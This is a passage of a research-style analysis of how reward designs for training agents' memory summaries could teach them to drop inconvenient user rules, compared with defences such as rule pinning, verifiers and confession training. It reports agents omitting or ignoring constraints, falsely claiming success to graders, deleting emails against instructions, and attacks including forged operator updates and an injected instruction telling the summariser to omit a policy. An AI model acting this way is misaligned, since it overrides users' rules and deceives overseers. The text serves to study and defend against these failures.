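The neutral rule shows how training affects summaries in general. Here training made them slightly better at keeping rules, so without an incentive to lose the binding rule, we would expect its retention to have risen to about 85%. Instead, it fell to 60%. The 5-point gap before training isn't evidence about the reward, because the reward couldn't have had any effect yet.

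If each percentage were based on 200 summaries, the margin of error on the 25-point result would be about 11 points either way. With 50 summaries, it would be about 22 points, making the result barely distinguishable from zero. These margins account only for chance differences in which summaries were chosen. Two training runs with the same reward can also end differently by chance, so the researchers would have to train several models under each condition.

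Another set of models could train on the same tasks and reward, with the summary tokens excluded from the training objective, as in one version of CompactionRL. If these models lost the binding rule just as often, the loss would be a side effect of training their other outputs. If they kept it, the reward on the summaries would be the likely cause.

If reward causes the loss, reversing the incentive should reverse the effect. The researchers could keep the same tasks and delays but give a score of zero to any attempt that breaks the binding rule. Obeying the rule would then raise the expected reward, so its retention should rise more than that of the neutral rule, perhaps from 80% to 95% while the neutral rule again goes from 85% to 90%. If retention of the binding rule fell under both rewards, an incentive to lose it could not explain the drop.

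Rewarding accurate records would not be a clean reversal. *TRUSTMEM* (2026), for example, describes a reward that includes a verifier's score for each memory update. Such a score could help an agent keep both rules, so an improvement would not show that the agent had lost one of them because obeying it reduced its reward.

If the omission rates for the two rules changed by the same amount under outcome reward, the result would be harder to interpret, because training may have been too short or the agent may have omitted the binding rule too rarely at the start for reward to reinforce the omission. A starting rate of 20%, as in the invented example, should provide enough omissions to learn from. If the rates still changed by the same amount after long training, and the split runs confirmed that dropping the binding rule increased reward, ordinary compression would be the better explanation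 for the losses in that setting.

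## Which reward designs strengthen or weaken the incentive?

A developer who found that outcome reward had taught an agent to drop rules would need a different reward, and the earlier worked example gives a way to compare the options. There, omitting the user's rule raises the agent's success rate from 60% to 95%, a gain of 0.35. Storing the rule costs k, and breaking it costs qc on average. Suppose the developer also pays b for a record that contains the rule. Keeping it then pays if

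qc + b ≥ 0.35 + k.

An outcome reward that ignores violations sets both terms on the left to zero. Most published alternatives raise b, and several also raise k.

### Penalties and later tasks

The simplest way to punish violations is to give a score of zero to any attempt that breaks the rule. An agent that omits the rule then has an expected score of 0.95(1 − q), where q is the share of violations the grader catches. If storage lowers the score by 0.01, keeping the rule gives a higher expected score once the grader catches about 38% of violations. Below that rate, a score of zero is too mild to remove the incentive to omit the rule.

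Such a penalty works only if the grader gets the rule from a source other than the agent's summary. The training algorithm must also apply the penalty to the summary's tokens. Otherwise the penalty discourages only the later actions, which the agent may have taken without access to the rule.

A developer can also train the agent on a series of tasks that share one memory. This should encourage the agent to record failed fixes, but it may strengthen the incentive to lose a user's rule that restricts the agent. If the rule lowers the agent's reward by 0.35 in each of ten tasks, losing it before the first task gains 3.5 in total. Later tasks weaken the incentive only if some of them reward knowing the rule, for example because the tests fail when the agent changes a shared file without asking, or because the agent has to answer a question about what the user ruled out.

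### What it costs to store a line

A length penalty raises k, but by how much depends on its shape. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, trained a monitor called ShadowMem that keeps its own notes on what an agent has done. Once the notes exceed 2,500 characters, the monitor's reward falls by

λ × (number of characters) / 5,000,

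with λ normally set to 1. The penalty counts the whole text, so it jumps from zero to 0.5 at the threshold. If the notes stand at 2,450 characters, adding a rule of 100 characters costs 0.51. The same line would cost nothing in shorter notes and 0.02 in longer ones.

Hy-Memory, the system by Fei and colleagues that credits a writer for facts a reader can recover, has a gentler penalty. The memory can grow for free up to a threshold, after which the deduction is

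0.3 × (e³ˣ − 1) / (e³ − 1),

where x rises from 0 at that threshold to 1 at an upper one. Halfway between them, the deduction is only about 0.05. A line costs about 20 times as much near the upper threshold as near the lower one, so a rule is most at risk when the agent has already written too much.

In *TRUSTMEM*, the compactness term is 0.05 times one minus the ratio of memory length to input length. Storing a 100-character rule from a 100,000-character conversation would lower the reward by 0.00005, which is so small that it matters only if no other part of the reward function rewards keeping the rule.

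ShadowMem reports that more attacks got past the monitor under a heavy length penalty. With the penalty's weight, λ, at 0.5 or 1, 8.3% of attacks succeeded, the same as with no penalty. With λ at 2, 20.8% did, and the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed fell from 94.4% to 83.3%. Wang and colleagues conclude that the notes had lost information relevant to safety. The reported attack rates are all multiples of 1/24, which suggests a test set of 24 attacks, so the increase may be from two successful attacks to five.

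Rewarding shorter records can improve performance. Removing the compactness term from *TRUSTMEM*'s reward lowered the average task score from 66.3 to 61.8, perhaps because redundant entries interfered with the task. This gives developers a good reason to keep length penalties, so another part of the reward has to protect stored rules that are inconvenient for the agent.

### Rewards for evidence that a reader can recover

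Fei and colleagues divide a conversation into chunks of about ten turns and score what the writer stored from each. For every chunk, they prepare short test questions about facts that first appeared there. After the writer has processed up to five chunks, the software retrieves memory entries relevant to each question, a frozen model answers from those entries alone, and a frozen judge grades the answer. Other questions combine facts from several chunks, and the judge credits each chunk for its facts that the answer recovered.

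The reward for chunk t is

s(t) = P(t) + 2·O(t) − 0.3·G(t).

P is the average score on the chunk's probes, O is the average credit from the wider questions, and G is the growth penalty before it is multiplied by its weight of 0.3. The algorithm compares eight attempts at the same chunk, so within a single attempt it can reinforce what the agent wrote about one chunk and discourage what the agent wrote about the next.

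A reward for recall alone would encourage the writer to store everything, so some of the probes are traps that test for things that should not be in memory, such as an assistant's generic encouragement. The writer can't avoid a trap by storing a shorter version of the useless text, because the reader would still find it.

This design could protect a user's rule. One type of probe checks that the writer has not reversed a negation or changed a statement's scope, so it would catch "never email clients" turning into "email clients." But the writer gets no reward for keeping a rule, or anything else, that no probe or wider question covers. Each chunk has at most three ordinary probes and one trap, and none of the eight listed types specifically covers rules for the agent or the agent's own mistakes.

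When a chunk has the full four probes and one of them tests a rule, losing that rule lowers P by 0.25. That is enough to discourage dropping the rule in Hy-Memory's training, because the frozen model only answers questions and a rule about how to work can't slow it down. If a developer added a reward for completing tasks, the 0.25 loss would be smaller than the 0.35 gain in the worked example.

Fei and colleagues report that their trained model averaged 55.5% across four memory systems, compared with 54.6% for Claude Opus 5 and 47.7% for the model they started from. They did not test removing one part of the reward at a time, so the improvement could come from the probes, the traps, the wider questions or an earlier training stage in which the model learned from a larger one.

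Shi, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Look Back to Reason Forward*, use a narrower definition of evidence. Their agent, ReMemR1, reads a long document piece by piece and can search its earlier memories. After each update, it earns

recall(new memory, answer) − recall(old memory, answer),

where recall is the share of words in the correct answer that also appear in the memory. If the answer is "Marie Curie," a memory that gains both words earns 1, and one that later loses them earns −1. The reward does not protect any other fact, even one the agent needs in order to work out the answer. A model could also raise its score by listing every plausible name.

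ReMemR1's training combines this reward and two smaller ones for individual steps with a reward for the final answer. Tests with 6,400 documents suggest that giving the step rewards too much weight lowers accuracy. Accuracy was 63.3% with the final-answer reward alone, 66.1% when that reward had 80% of the weight, and 52.0% when it had 20%. A developer who added a similar term for rules could face the same trade-off, since making the term large enough to outweigh the gain from omission might also distract the agent from the task.

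### Credit from later judgements

ShadowMem has two parts, a memory manager that updates the monitor's notes at each step and a judge that reads them before approving or blocking the agent's next action. The same small model plays both roles. If the manager earned reward only when the next judgement was right, it would have no reason to keep a clue that becomes important several steps later. Wang and colleagues therefore pass back credit from every later judgement:

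R(t) = Σ γᵏ⁻ᵗ · 1[judgement k is correct], summed over all steps k from t onwards.

The term in brackets is 1 for a correct judgement and 0 for a wrong one. When γ is 0, only the immediate judgement counts. The attack success rate was 12.5% with γ at 0, 8.3% with γ between 0.25 and 0.5, and 16.7% with γ at 0.99. If there were 24 attacks, these rates correspond to three, two and four successes, so they are only weak evidence that limiting credit to the next step makes the notes worse.

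The best setting also reflects the short attacks, which averaged 3.4 turns. With γ at 0.25, a correct judgement ten steps later adds about one millionth to the reward for the current notes. Training an agent to keep a user's rule that first matters after hours of work would require a much higher γ, but at 0.99 the credit from many later judgements appears to have made training noisier.

ShadowMem's manager gets no reward when the agent finishes its job, so it has no incentive to drop a rule that slows the agent down. This is more promising than the discount. But the reward only encourages the manager to keep information that helps the judge match its training labels, which mark actions as malicious or not. To protect an ordinary side constraint, a developer would also have to label violations that look harmless, such as sending a draft before the user has seen it.

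### A verdict on every change to memory

*TRUSTMEM* comes closest to a general faithfulness reward. After each update, a frozen language model checks whether the agent has preserved the important new information, kept valid old entries and avoided adding anything unsupported. This verifier gives a score between 0 and 1, and the full reward is

R = R_task + R_act + 0.1·R_ver + 0.05·R_eff + 0.1·R_type.

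R_task scores the answers to later questions, R_ver is the verifier's score, and R_eff is the compactness term. The other two terms check that the memory commands can run and that the stored text is specific.

The verifier easily outweighs the compactness term. If omitting a rule lowers the verifier's score from 0.9 to 0.5, the reward falls by 0.04, hundreds of times more than the agent gains from the compactness term by storing one line fewer. But if the rule were binding and omitting it raised task success by 0.35, the omission would still increase the total reward.

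*TRUSTMEM* also uses the verifier separately from the task score. It compares the highest- and lowest-scoring of eight updates to the same memory and, if their verifier scores differ by more than 0.15, trains the model to prefer the higher-scoring one. This could discourage an omission that helps the agent succeed. It is unclear whether this would outweigh the task score, because the preference term's own weight is low and the two updates may differ in many ways besides the rule.

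Removing the verifier's score lowered the average task score from 66.3 to 58.7. Using the verifier's scores only as a reward, without the direct comparison of updates, lowered it to 60.3. The full method omitted important information in 8.1% of updates, compared with about 13.5% for the next best system. This improvement is less surprising because a judging model measured the omissions using much the same kinds of error that the verifier had penalised during training.

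The trained agent performed much worse on HaluMem, a separate benchmark of long conversations in which some facts need updating. It made 46.8% of the required updates correctly and missed 48.6%. These updates resemble the user corrections discussed earlier, so training with a verifier evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent will record such corrections.

One of the paper's examples shows why such checks could matter for prohibitions. According to the source passage, nothing survived of the mosaics that once covered a church's walls and dome, but a competing system recorded the mosaics as covering the walls and dome. The same mistake in a user's rule would turn a ban into a permission. The verifier might catch it because it receives both the original passage and the new entry. It is less dependable for omissions because it has to judge what was important, and a brief request about working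 methods may not look important in a long conversation about something else.

### Does the agent act as it would with its full history?

RECAP, the method by Jiang and colleagues, judges a summary by its effects on behaviour. After compaction, the agent continues from the summary. For each token it then writes, the algorithm compares the probabilities the model assigns given the summary with those it would assign given the full history. The measure of difference is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same. The training objective is

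J = J_task − λ·D,

where D is the expected sum of these divergences up to the next compaction or the end of the task.

Suppose an agent with its full history would change a shared file without asking 2% of the time, but would do so 90% of the time with a summary that omits the rule. Treating this as a single choice, the divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.02) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.98) ≈ 3.2.

With λ at 0.03, the best value in the coding experiments, the penalty for the omission is about 0.10 each time the choice arises. The agent would have to face the choice four times before the total penalty exceeded 0.35. Training rescales rewards, so these figures only illustrate that the total penalty grows with the number of times the rule matters.

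RECAP can preserve obedience only if the agent obeys when it has its full history. If the agent would change the file 90% of the time with or without the rule in view, the divergence is zero and a summary that omits the rule isn't penalized. An agent may not obey even with its full history, as gpt-oss-120b often chose responses that broke a rule contained there. Similarly, an agent that would hide a mistake when it has its full history gains nothing by writing a summary that leads it to admit the mistake.

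The standard of comparison can also shift during training, because the model with the full history and the model with the summary share the same weights. Task reward still acts on everything the agent does before its first compaction. If that reward teaches the agent to ignore visible rules, RECAP will treat that disobedience as the behaviour to preserve.

An agent also loses no reward for omitting a rule from its current summary if the rule doesn't affect anything until after the next compaction. At that compaction, the agent summarises a working context that already lacks the rule, so comparing the new summary with that context would not reveal the loss.

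RECAP trains both the summaries and the actions that follow them. Jiang and colleagues tested each part separately.

| Added to the task reward | Search: accuracy | Search: average summary length | Coding: accuracy | Coding: average summary length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58.2% | 1,146 | 46.8% | 966 |
| Penalty on summaries only | 56.7% | 1,788 | 47.9% | 917 |
| Training of later actions only | 60.3% | 468 | 47.1% | 557 |
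| Both | 62.8% | 709 | 51.1% | 1,003 |

The penalty on summaries did not reliably help by itself. Training only the later actions made summaries much shorter without lowering accuracy, possibly because the agent learned to do without some of the information. An agent trained this way might learn to ask before changing any shared file, even when its summary contains no such rule. The user would get the right behaviour, but an auditor would not find the instruction in the summary, and the agent would still ask a later user who didn't want to be asked.

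### Auxiliary training before reinforcement learning

*KEEPER* adds its extra training signals before reinforcement learning starts. The agent first learns to imitate recorded examples. At this stage, *KEEPER* adds up to four losses, scores that training tries to reduce, which act on the model's internal representation of its memory:

- Reward preservation trains the representation to predict a reward label for the current step.
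- Predictive preservation trains it to predict the situation that follows.
- Semantic anchoring brings it closer in meaning to a reference memory.
- Update stability makes it less sensitive to changes in the previous memory.

To measure update stability, the software alters the previous memory and calculates ρ, the change in the representation divided by the change in the memory's meaning. The loss is max(0, ρ − 1)², so there is no penalty unless the representation changes more than the memory's meaning does. The loss is meant to stop old errors from spreading, but it might also make the agent less responsive to a correction in its memory.

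An agent trained by imitation alone scored 45.2 on unseen tasks in ScienceWorld, a text-based science simulation. Adding reward preservation raised the score to 49.0 and adding update stability raised it to 48.6, while predictive preservation lowered it to 44.5 and semantic anchoring to 40.9. Using all four together gave a score of 47.7. After reinforcement learning, the agent trained with reward preservation still scored highest, at 50.5, compared with 42.1 for the agent that had learned by imitation alone.

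Semantic anchoring is the closest of the four to a faithfulness reward, and it produced the lowest score before reinforcement learning. Developers who choose methods by task score would discard it. However, *KEEPER* trains the representation and does not measure whether the written memories became more accurate, so the result doesn't show that accurate records hurt performance.

*KEEPER* switches off all four losses during reinforcement learning, so they cannot counteract an incentive that arises at that stage. The losses could still slow the incentive's effect if they made omissions rare before reinforcement learning began. They might do so if the reference memories included the user's rules.

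### What the experiments measured

The main experiments on these designs tested neither of the two cases that matter most here: whether a trained writer keeps a side constraint that lowers its task score, and whether it records its own error when it would score better by leaving the error out.

| Design | What the reward can protect | What the main experiments measured |
|---|---|---|
| Hy-Memory, Fei and colleagues | Facts covered by the probes and wider questions | Scores on memory, personalisation and coding questions |
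| ReMemR1, Shi and colleagues | Words in the correct answer | Accuracy on questions about long documents |
| ShadowMem, Wang and colleagues | Whatever helps a judge recognise malicious actions | Successful attacks and completed legitimate tasks |
| *TRUSTMEM* | Whatever the verifier considers important | Answers to questions, and errors in memory updates |
| RECAP, Jiang and colleagues | Information that changes behaviour before the next compaction | Task success, tool use and summary length |
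| *KEEPER* | Depends on the auxiliary loss | Task scores, and false claims in one example without the added losses |

RECAP's experiments never put the original task instructions at risk. ShadowMem tested safety most directly, but in its main experiment the user was the attacker, and the monitor had to resist the user's instructions. TRUSTMEM measured the accuracy of the record, but its training material was mostly documents, questions and classification examples, where remembering an instruction rarely makes a task harder.

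### When the grader reads the agent's own account

A grader who relies on the agent's report creates a different incentive, because the report affects the reward directly. Suppose an agent has failed at a task. If it claims success and the grader believes it, it earns 1. The grader detects the false claim with probability v and then deducts d. If the agent admits the failure, it earns a. Honesty pays if

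a ≥ 1 − v − vd.

A grader that sees only the agent's report can't detect a false one, so v, the chance of detection, is zero and an admission would have to earn as much as a success. Checking the report against a log helps only if the checker is reliable. With the judging model that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tried, v would be about 0.41, so if detected false reports brought no deduction, an admission would still have to earn 0.59 times as much as a success.

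Self-grading is worse, because training changes the grader along with the agent. Each inflated grade makes later ones more likely, so v may fall as training continues.

If the reward for admitting failure is raised until it nearly matches the reward for success, the agent has little reason to do the work. Training on "confessions" avoids this by rewarding honesty about misconduct separately from the task. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (December 2025) introduced the method as an early proof of concept that trains models to report when they break instructions or take unintended shortcuts. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI applied it to a version of GPT-5 Thinking.

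With separate rewards for the task and for honesty, an agent that fails and admits the failure gets no task reward but the full honesty reward. An agent that succeeds by breaking a rule keeps its task reward and earns more by confessing. This removes the main reason to hide misconduct from the grader, but it doesn't discourage the misconduct. In the worked example, the agent could still omit the rule, succeed 95% of the time and confess afterwards.

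The agent may also be unable to confess a violation if its summary no longer includes the rule it broke. It can then honestly report that it broke no instructions it knows of. A grader who sees only the same shortened context would accept and reward that report, even though it leaves out the violation.

A grader that sees the full history could withhold credit when the confession is missing. This would give the agent a reason to keep the rule if the algorithm also applied the honesty reward to the earlier summary. The honesty reward would then work like a penalty for undetected forgetting, and it would have to exceed the 0.35 the agent gains by omitting the rule. If the algorithm applied the reward only to the confession, the agent could become more candid about what it remembers without learning to remember more.

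### Cutting credit from later outcomes

Losing a binding constraint is a strategy with two steps. The agent omits the rule now and benefits later, when nothing in its context tells it to stop and ask. *MONA* (2025), short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, describes a way of training that would stop reward from reinforcing the first step because of the second. The algorithm optimises each step only for the reward it receives at that step:

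r = rᴵ + rᴬ.

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves future prospects. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways the overseer recognises as useful. If a plan works for reasons the overseer can't follow, the agent gets no extra reward for its later success.

For a summary in the worked example, this design removes the 0.35 from the calculation. Suppose the overseer gives a bonus of 0.05 for keeping the rule, and storing it lowers the reward by 0.01. The agent then gets more reward by keeping the rule, whereas an ordinary outcome reward with the same bonus would favour losing it. If the overseer doesn't notice the rule, the agent gets 0.01 more by leaving it out. Whether the overseer notices the rule therefore matters more than the size of the bonus.

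The same change would remove most of the benefit of using outcome reward to train memory. A summary's immediate reward is zero, or negative with a length penalty, because its value comes from later work. CompactionRL and AutoCompact could reinforce summaries that led to working code without anyone specifying which details mattered. Under *MONA*, the agent would learn to keep an obscure file path or error message only if the overseer foresaw that it would be needed.

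Training would then depend on the kind of judgement about summary quality that Li and colleagues chose to avoid in CompactionRL, and it could reward a summary that merely looks thorough. *MONA* makes this trade-off, replacing multi-step reward hacking with single-step hacking, which it describes as easier to address. For a memory record, the overseer would at least have the definite task of comparing one summary with one history, though the history could run to 100,000 tokens and a rule within it might be only one sentence.

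Hy-Memory suggests how an overseer might judge summaries without rereading everything, because its prepared questions give a summary credit before any later task has succeeded or failed. Developers could also let each outcome affect the reward for only a few earlier steps and rely on approval for the rest. That would preserve some of the useful feedback about file paths and error messages. But a rule to ask before changing shared files can slow the agent as soon as it resumes work, so giving outcome credit to even a few earlier steps could restore much of the reward for losing the rule.

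## Can storage rules protect a record that the agent would do better without?

A developer can also leave the reward alone and stop the agent from deciding whether the summary includes the user's rule. In the worked example, the agent gains 0.35 by leaving the rule out, because the reader then changes shared files without asking. Suppose the software adds the user's exact words to every summary, whatever the agent wrote. An obedient reader then succeeds 60% of the time whether or not the agent includes the rule, so the agent gains nothing by leaving it out.

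In the influence diagram, this removes the arrow from the write decision to the part of the record that holds the rule. The agent then has no instrumental control incentive on the rule, because it can't learn from reward to change something its choices don't affect.

The agent can still influence the later action through the rest of the summary, which it writes. A false sentence such as "The user approved all the remaining changes" could lead even a reader that obeys the rule to go ahead. The reader can also see the rule and ignore it.

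The protection has to be reliable, too. If the software restores the rule in a share r of cases, the agent still gains 0.35 × (1 − r) on average by omitting it. At 90% reliability the gain is 0.035, a tenth of the original, and training could still reinforce the omission.

### Putting the rule back

*Governance Decay* tests a method called constraint pinning. The software copies each rule into a buffer that compaction does not change, inserts the exact wording after every compaction, and checks that the new context still implies the rule. The seven models broke no rules in 189 episodes with pinning, but they broke rules in 30% of episodes after ordinary compaction. The pinned text took up about 47 tokens, less than 0.5% of a 10,000-token history.

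An agent that refused everything would also break no rules, so the study included requests that the rules allowed, such as emailing someone inside the company. Agents carried out 99% of these requests when the rules were pinned and 90% when the rule stayed in its original place in the full history, and they wrongly refused the rest.

A simpler option for operators is to put a policy in the system message, which holds their standing instructions to the model and which some software never compacts. Compaction caused no extra violations of a policy placed there. It raised violations by 50 percentage points when the same policy was a user's instruction, by 45 when it was a memory entry and by 33 when it came from a tool. But a user who types a rule into a chat usually can't edit the system message.

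The study compared these defences on three models and five company policies, with ordinary compaction and with an attack in which a document contained an instruction for the summariser to omit the policy.

| Defence | Violations, ordinary compaction | Violations, attack on the summary |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 42% |
| Prompt marking outside text as untrusted | 43% | 45% |
| Policy in the system message | 0% | 0% |
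| Pinning | 0% | 0% |

Even with the rule pinned, agents broke it in 17% of episodes when a recent message posed as an operator's update replacing the pinned policies. Labelling the pinned rules as the operator's, and as impossible to override in conversation, only reduced this to 10%. The real policy and the forged update both appear as text in the same context, and the model can't reliably distinguish which has authority. *Governance Decay* concludes that operators need a channel outside that text for changing policies.

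This weakness matters even without an attacker. If the agent happened to write in a summary that the operator had withdrawn a rule, and then succeeded more often, outcome reward would reinforce writing such claims. The agent would learn to bypass the pinned rule without changing its stored text.

### Finding the rules to protect

To pin a rule, the software needs text it can quote, so someone or something has to find the rule first. Wang and colleagues used a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, for this. The model checks each user message for side constraints and adds any it finds to a list, which the software then attaches to the summary.

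| Kind of history | Rules kept by the summary | Rules kept by the extractor | Compliance with the summary alone | Compliance with the list added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 11.6% | 93.7% | 54.4% | 96.2% |
| Research | 5.4% | 95.1% | 53.7% | 96.3% |
| Chat | 1.1% | 90.3% | 53.9% | 93.4% |

Compliance can exceed the share of rules kept because the model often chose the compliant response without seeing the rule. The gain of about 40 points is still large, and it came without changing the model that writes the summary.

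The extractor reads only user messages, so nothing the agent writes can affect the list, as the argument about incentives requires. For the same reason, the list will miss a company policy that the agent found in a document, as well as the agent's own mistakes unless the user mentions them.

The 15 rules in this test were also explicit instructions, but people often only imply a rule. A user might say, "The last person who touched that table took billing down for a day," and expect the agent to leave the table alone. An extractor that stores only explicit instructions will miss this rule, while one that also infers rules from hints may turn passing remarks into permanent restrictions.

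Quoting a rule exactly can also fail, because an instruction like "Don't delete the second one" is useless once the list it refers to is gone. *Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls this misbinding, where the rule stays visible but no longer applies to the right person, object or condition. Of the failures studied in the paper, misbinding had the weakest evidence. A careful extractor would still have to store what a rule refers to along with its words.

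### A rule in view can still lose

In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, restating the user's rule cut the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In those 13 sessions, the agent deleted emails even though the rule was in its context.

The rest of the summary may have contributed, since compaction could also recast the job as deleting unwanted emails. If it did, restoring "Don't act until I tell you to" would leave that description in place, and the agent would read two conflicting accounts of what the user wants.

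A model can also stop following a rule without any compaction. *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers* (2026) reports a test in which a very small model (0.5 billion parameters) had a system message telling it to answer only in French. Only 31% of its long outputs stayed entirely in French. Increasing the model's attention to the system message raised this to 94%. A model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 84% without that increase, so the problem may be much smaller in the models that people use as agents.

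Rules can also outgrow the space reserved for them. Santos-Grueiro found that when this happened, simple pinning let the agent continue with an incomplete set of policies in 25 of 48 cases, with no warning. When the system checked beforehand whether the whole set would fit, the agent stopped in all 25 of those cases. A user would probably prefer an agent that halts to one that quietly works with only some of its rules, though frequent halts would tempt developers to switch the check off.

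In a separate test, Santos-Grueiro found no unsafe proposals in 90 trials, although the policy was missing or damaged in some conditions. The final request in that test was neutral, whereas the agents in *Governance Decay* received requests they could fulfil by taking a forbidden action. A missing rule seems to cause harm mainly when something prompts the agent to do what the rule forbids.

### Keeping the whole history

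Software can save everything instead of picking out the rules. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* tested this by having the software write the full history to a file. The agent still continued from a summary, which included the file's location. Task scores did not improve on any of the three benchmarks, and GPT-5.3-Codex's score on reproducing research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24.

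A saved history preserves raw events, including the user's exact words and the agent's errors. But storing a standing rule there does little to keep the agent following it unless the agent looks for the rule, and an agent whose summary omits the rule has no particular reason to look. Task scores would be a poor measure of whether agents recover rules this way, because following a rule often doesn't raise the score.

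Reward can also shape how often the agent opens the file. If the agent checks it in a fraction g of attempts and obeys what it finds, omitting the rule from the summary still gains 0.35 × (1 − g), ignoring the time spent reading. Outcome reward would then favour checking less often for rules that slow the work down, but would still favour searching for a forgotten file path.

The file is more useful to a grader or auditor, who can compare the agent's conduct with what the user said.

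### Keeping events and discarding the lessons

An agent that learns from past tasks can store interpretations, such as "this tool is unreliable," as well as records of what happened. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, propose a design called Anti-Persistence that stores the agent's past actions and observations, and whether each attempt succeeded, but never stores interpretations. For a new task, the software retrieves a few similar attempts and either shows them to the agent directly or has a model draw guidance from them. The guidance can describe actions that worked, set out a plan, or warn against past failures. The software discards the guidance when the task ends.

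Averaged over three models and three text-based benchmarks, Anti-Persistence succeeded on 59.9% of new tasks. Storing only past attempts gave 53.5%, storing only lessons 49.0%, and storing both 49.3%.

Those systems differed in several ways, so a narrower comparison is more informative. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou kept the same method of writing guidance and changed only whether the software stored it. Discarding the guidance was better in all four settings. The difference ranged from 3.3 percentage points for Qwen3-Coder-Next to 28 points for Llama-4-Scout, both on the same benchmark of simulated household tasks.

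Even vetted lessons could lower an agent's success. On a shopping benchmark, having GPT-5.5 select which lessons to keep raised the success rate of an agent that relied on stored lessons from 38.7% to 46.0%. But permanently adding the selected lessons to Anti-Persistence lowered its success rate from 56.0% to 44.0%. This was a single auxiliary test without an estimate of uncertainty, but it is a reason to be careful about protecting interpretations as firmly as rules.

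Anti-Persistence would stop an agent from hiding a failure by leaving it out of its notes, because the software stores the attempt and its outcome. It can't stop an old error from returning, though. If bad guidance led the agent to act badly, those actions stay on record, and a model may later draw the same bad lesson from them. The stored outcomes must also come from a trustworthy source. In these benchmarks the environment supplied them, but an agent that graded its own work could still record a failure as a success.

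This design only weakly protects a user's standing rule. The software retrieves attempts that resemble the current task, so it might never retrieve a rule that the user stated during a very different task.

### Rules that should change or disappear

Protecting every record causes a different problem, because users change their minds. A pinned instruction to wait for approval becomes an obstacle once the user has approved. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites experiments with a memory system called TEPA, in which a memory that could only grow did worse than no memory once earlier facts had reversed. Withdrawing the contradicted entries preserved accuracy.

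Someone therefore needs the power to retire a rule. If the agent has that power, it again has an incentive to misuse the record, because marking an inconvenient rule as outdated works as well as deleting it. The software could let the agent propose a change and require the user to confirm it. It could also keep the old rule with a note of who withdrew it and when, so that a reader doesn't mistake the old version for the current one.

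Some records should be deleted. In *Forgetful but Faithful*, Alqithami (2025) argues that an agent that never forgets will keep sensitive details long after they are useful, and points to the right to erasure in European data protection law. His design gives each memory a sensitivity score, which the software weighs against the memory's usefulness when space runs short. In 300 simulated runs, a policy combining several ways of forgetting had the best overall score for coherence, completed goals, social recall, privacy and cost. Simulations are weak evidence about real users, but these show that an agent can be designed to forget without ruining its work.

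A user's request or a fixed expiry date can trigger this kind of deletion without going through the agent's write policy, and reward has no influence on either trigger. Finding every copy is harder. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keeping the messages behind a stored memory for as long as the memory exists, so that an auditor can trace it. If the software erases such a message at a user's request, it must also erase the memory or keep one that an auditor can no longer check. They suggest keeping sensitive text in an encrypted or restricted store, and they list retention rules for audit records as an open problem.

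### Would training teach the agent to obey a protected rule?

Suppose the software always shows the rule and the agent disregards it in a share d of attempts. With a pure outcome reward, the gradient towards disregarding the rule has the same form as the one for omitting it, d(1 − d) × 0.35. If the model that acts is also being trained, protecting the record shifts the training pressure from what the agent writes to how it treats what it reads. If that model is frozen, it can't learn to ignore the rule, and the only way left around it is misleading text elsewhere in the summary.

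Protection may still slow the learning of violations, because models start out disobeying rules less often than they omit them. In the inbox experiment, 75% of continuations began from a summary without the rule, while agents deleted emails in 13% of those where the user restated it. Used as starting rates in the worked example, these give gradients of about 0.066 for omission and 0.040 for disobedience. *Governance Decay* found no violations in 189 episodes with pinning, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 2%. At 2%, the gradient is only 0.007, so training would still teach disobedience, but slowly.

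*Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request* (2026) gives some indirect evidence. It trained small models to answer correctly on prompts that also asked for the answer after a particular marker. In one model, a strict measure of answering as requested rose by 63 percentage points when the reward required the marker, but by only 7 when the reward checked just the answer. Seeing the instruction during training was therefore not enough to teach the model to follow it. However, the requested format was a harmless convention, whereas following a rule that protects an unhelpful record would lower the reward.

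The developer would still have to penalise violations to give the agent an incentive to obey. For some rules, the software can instead block the forbidden action, as Santos-Grueiro recommends. An agent gains nothing by ignoring a spending limit if the payment never goes through. Few developers seem to do this consistently. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study of instruction files for coding agents in which 84–96% of the security rules had no matching control in the software. And a program can enforce a spending limit more easily than a request to read the old design notes before proposing a new design.

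The tests of pinning, extraction, saved histories and Anti-Persistence all used models with fixed weights, so they do not show whether training would teach an agent to obey protected rules or to discount them. AutoCompact and RECAP come closer to testing this, since both trained agents while the software preserved the original task text. Both report task success and summary quality, but neither compares how often the agent obeyed an inconvenient instruction in that text before and after training.

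The experiment with rules about configuration files and test files could answer the question if it were changed to pin both rules and train the acting model. If the model began asking less often before changing configuration files, where asking slows it down, but still asked as often about test files, it would have learned to discount a rule it could still see.
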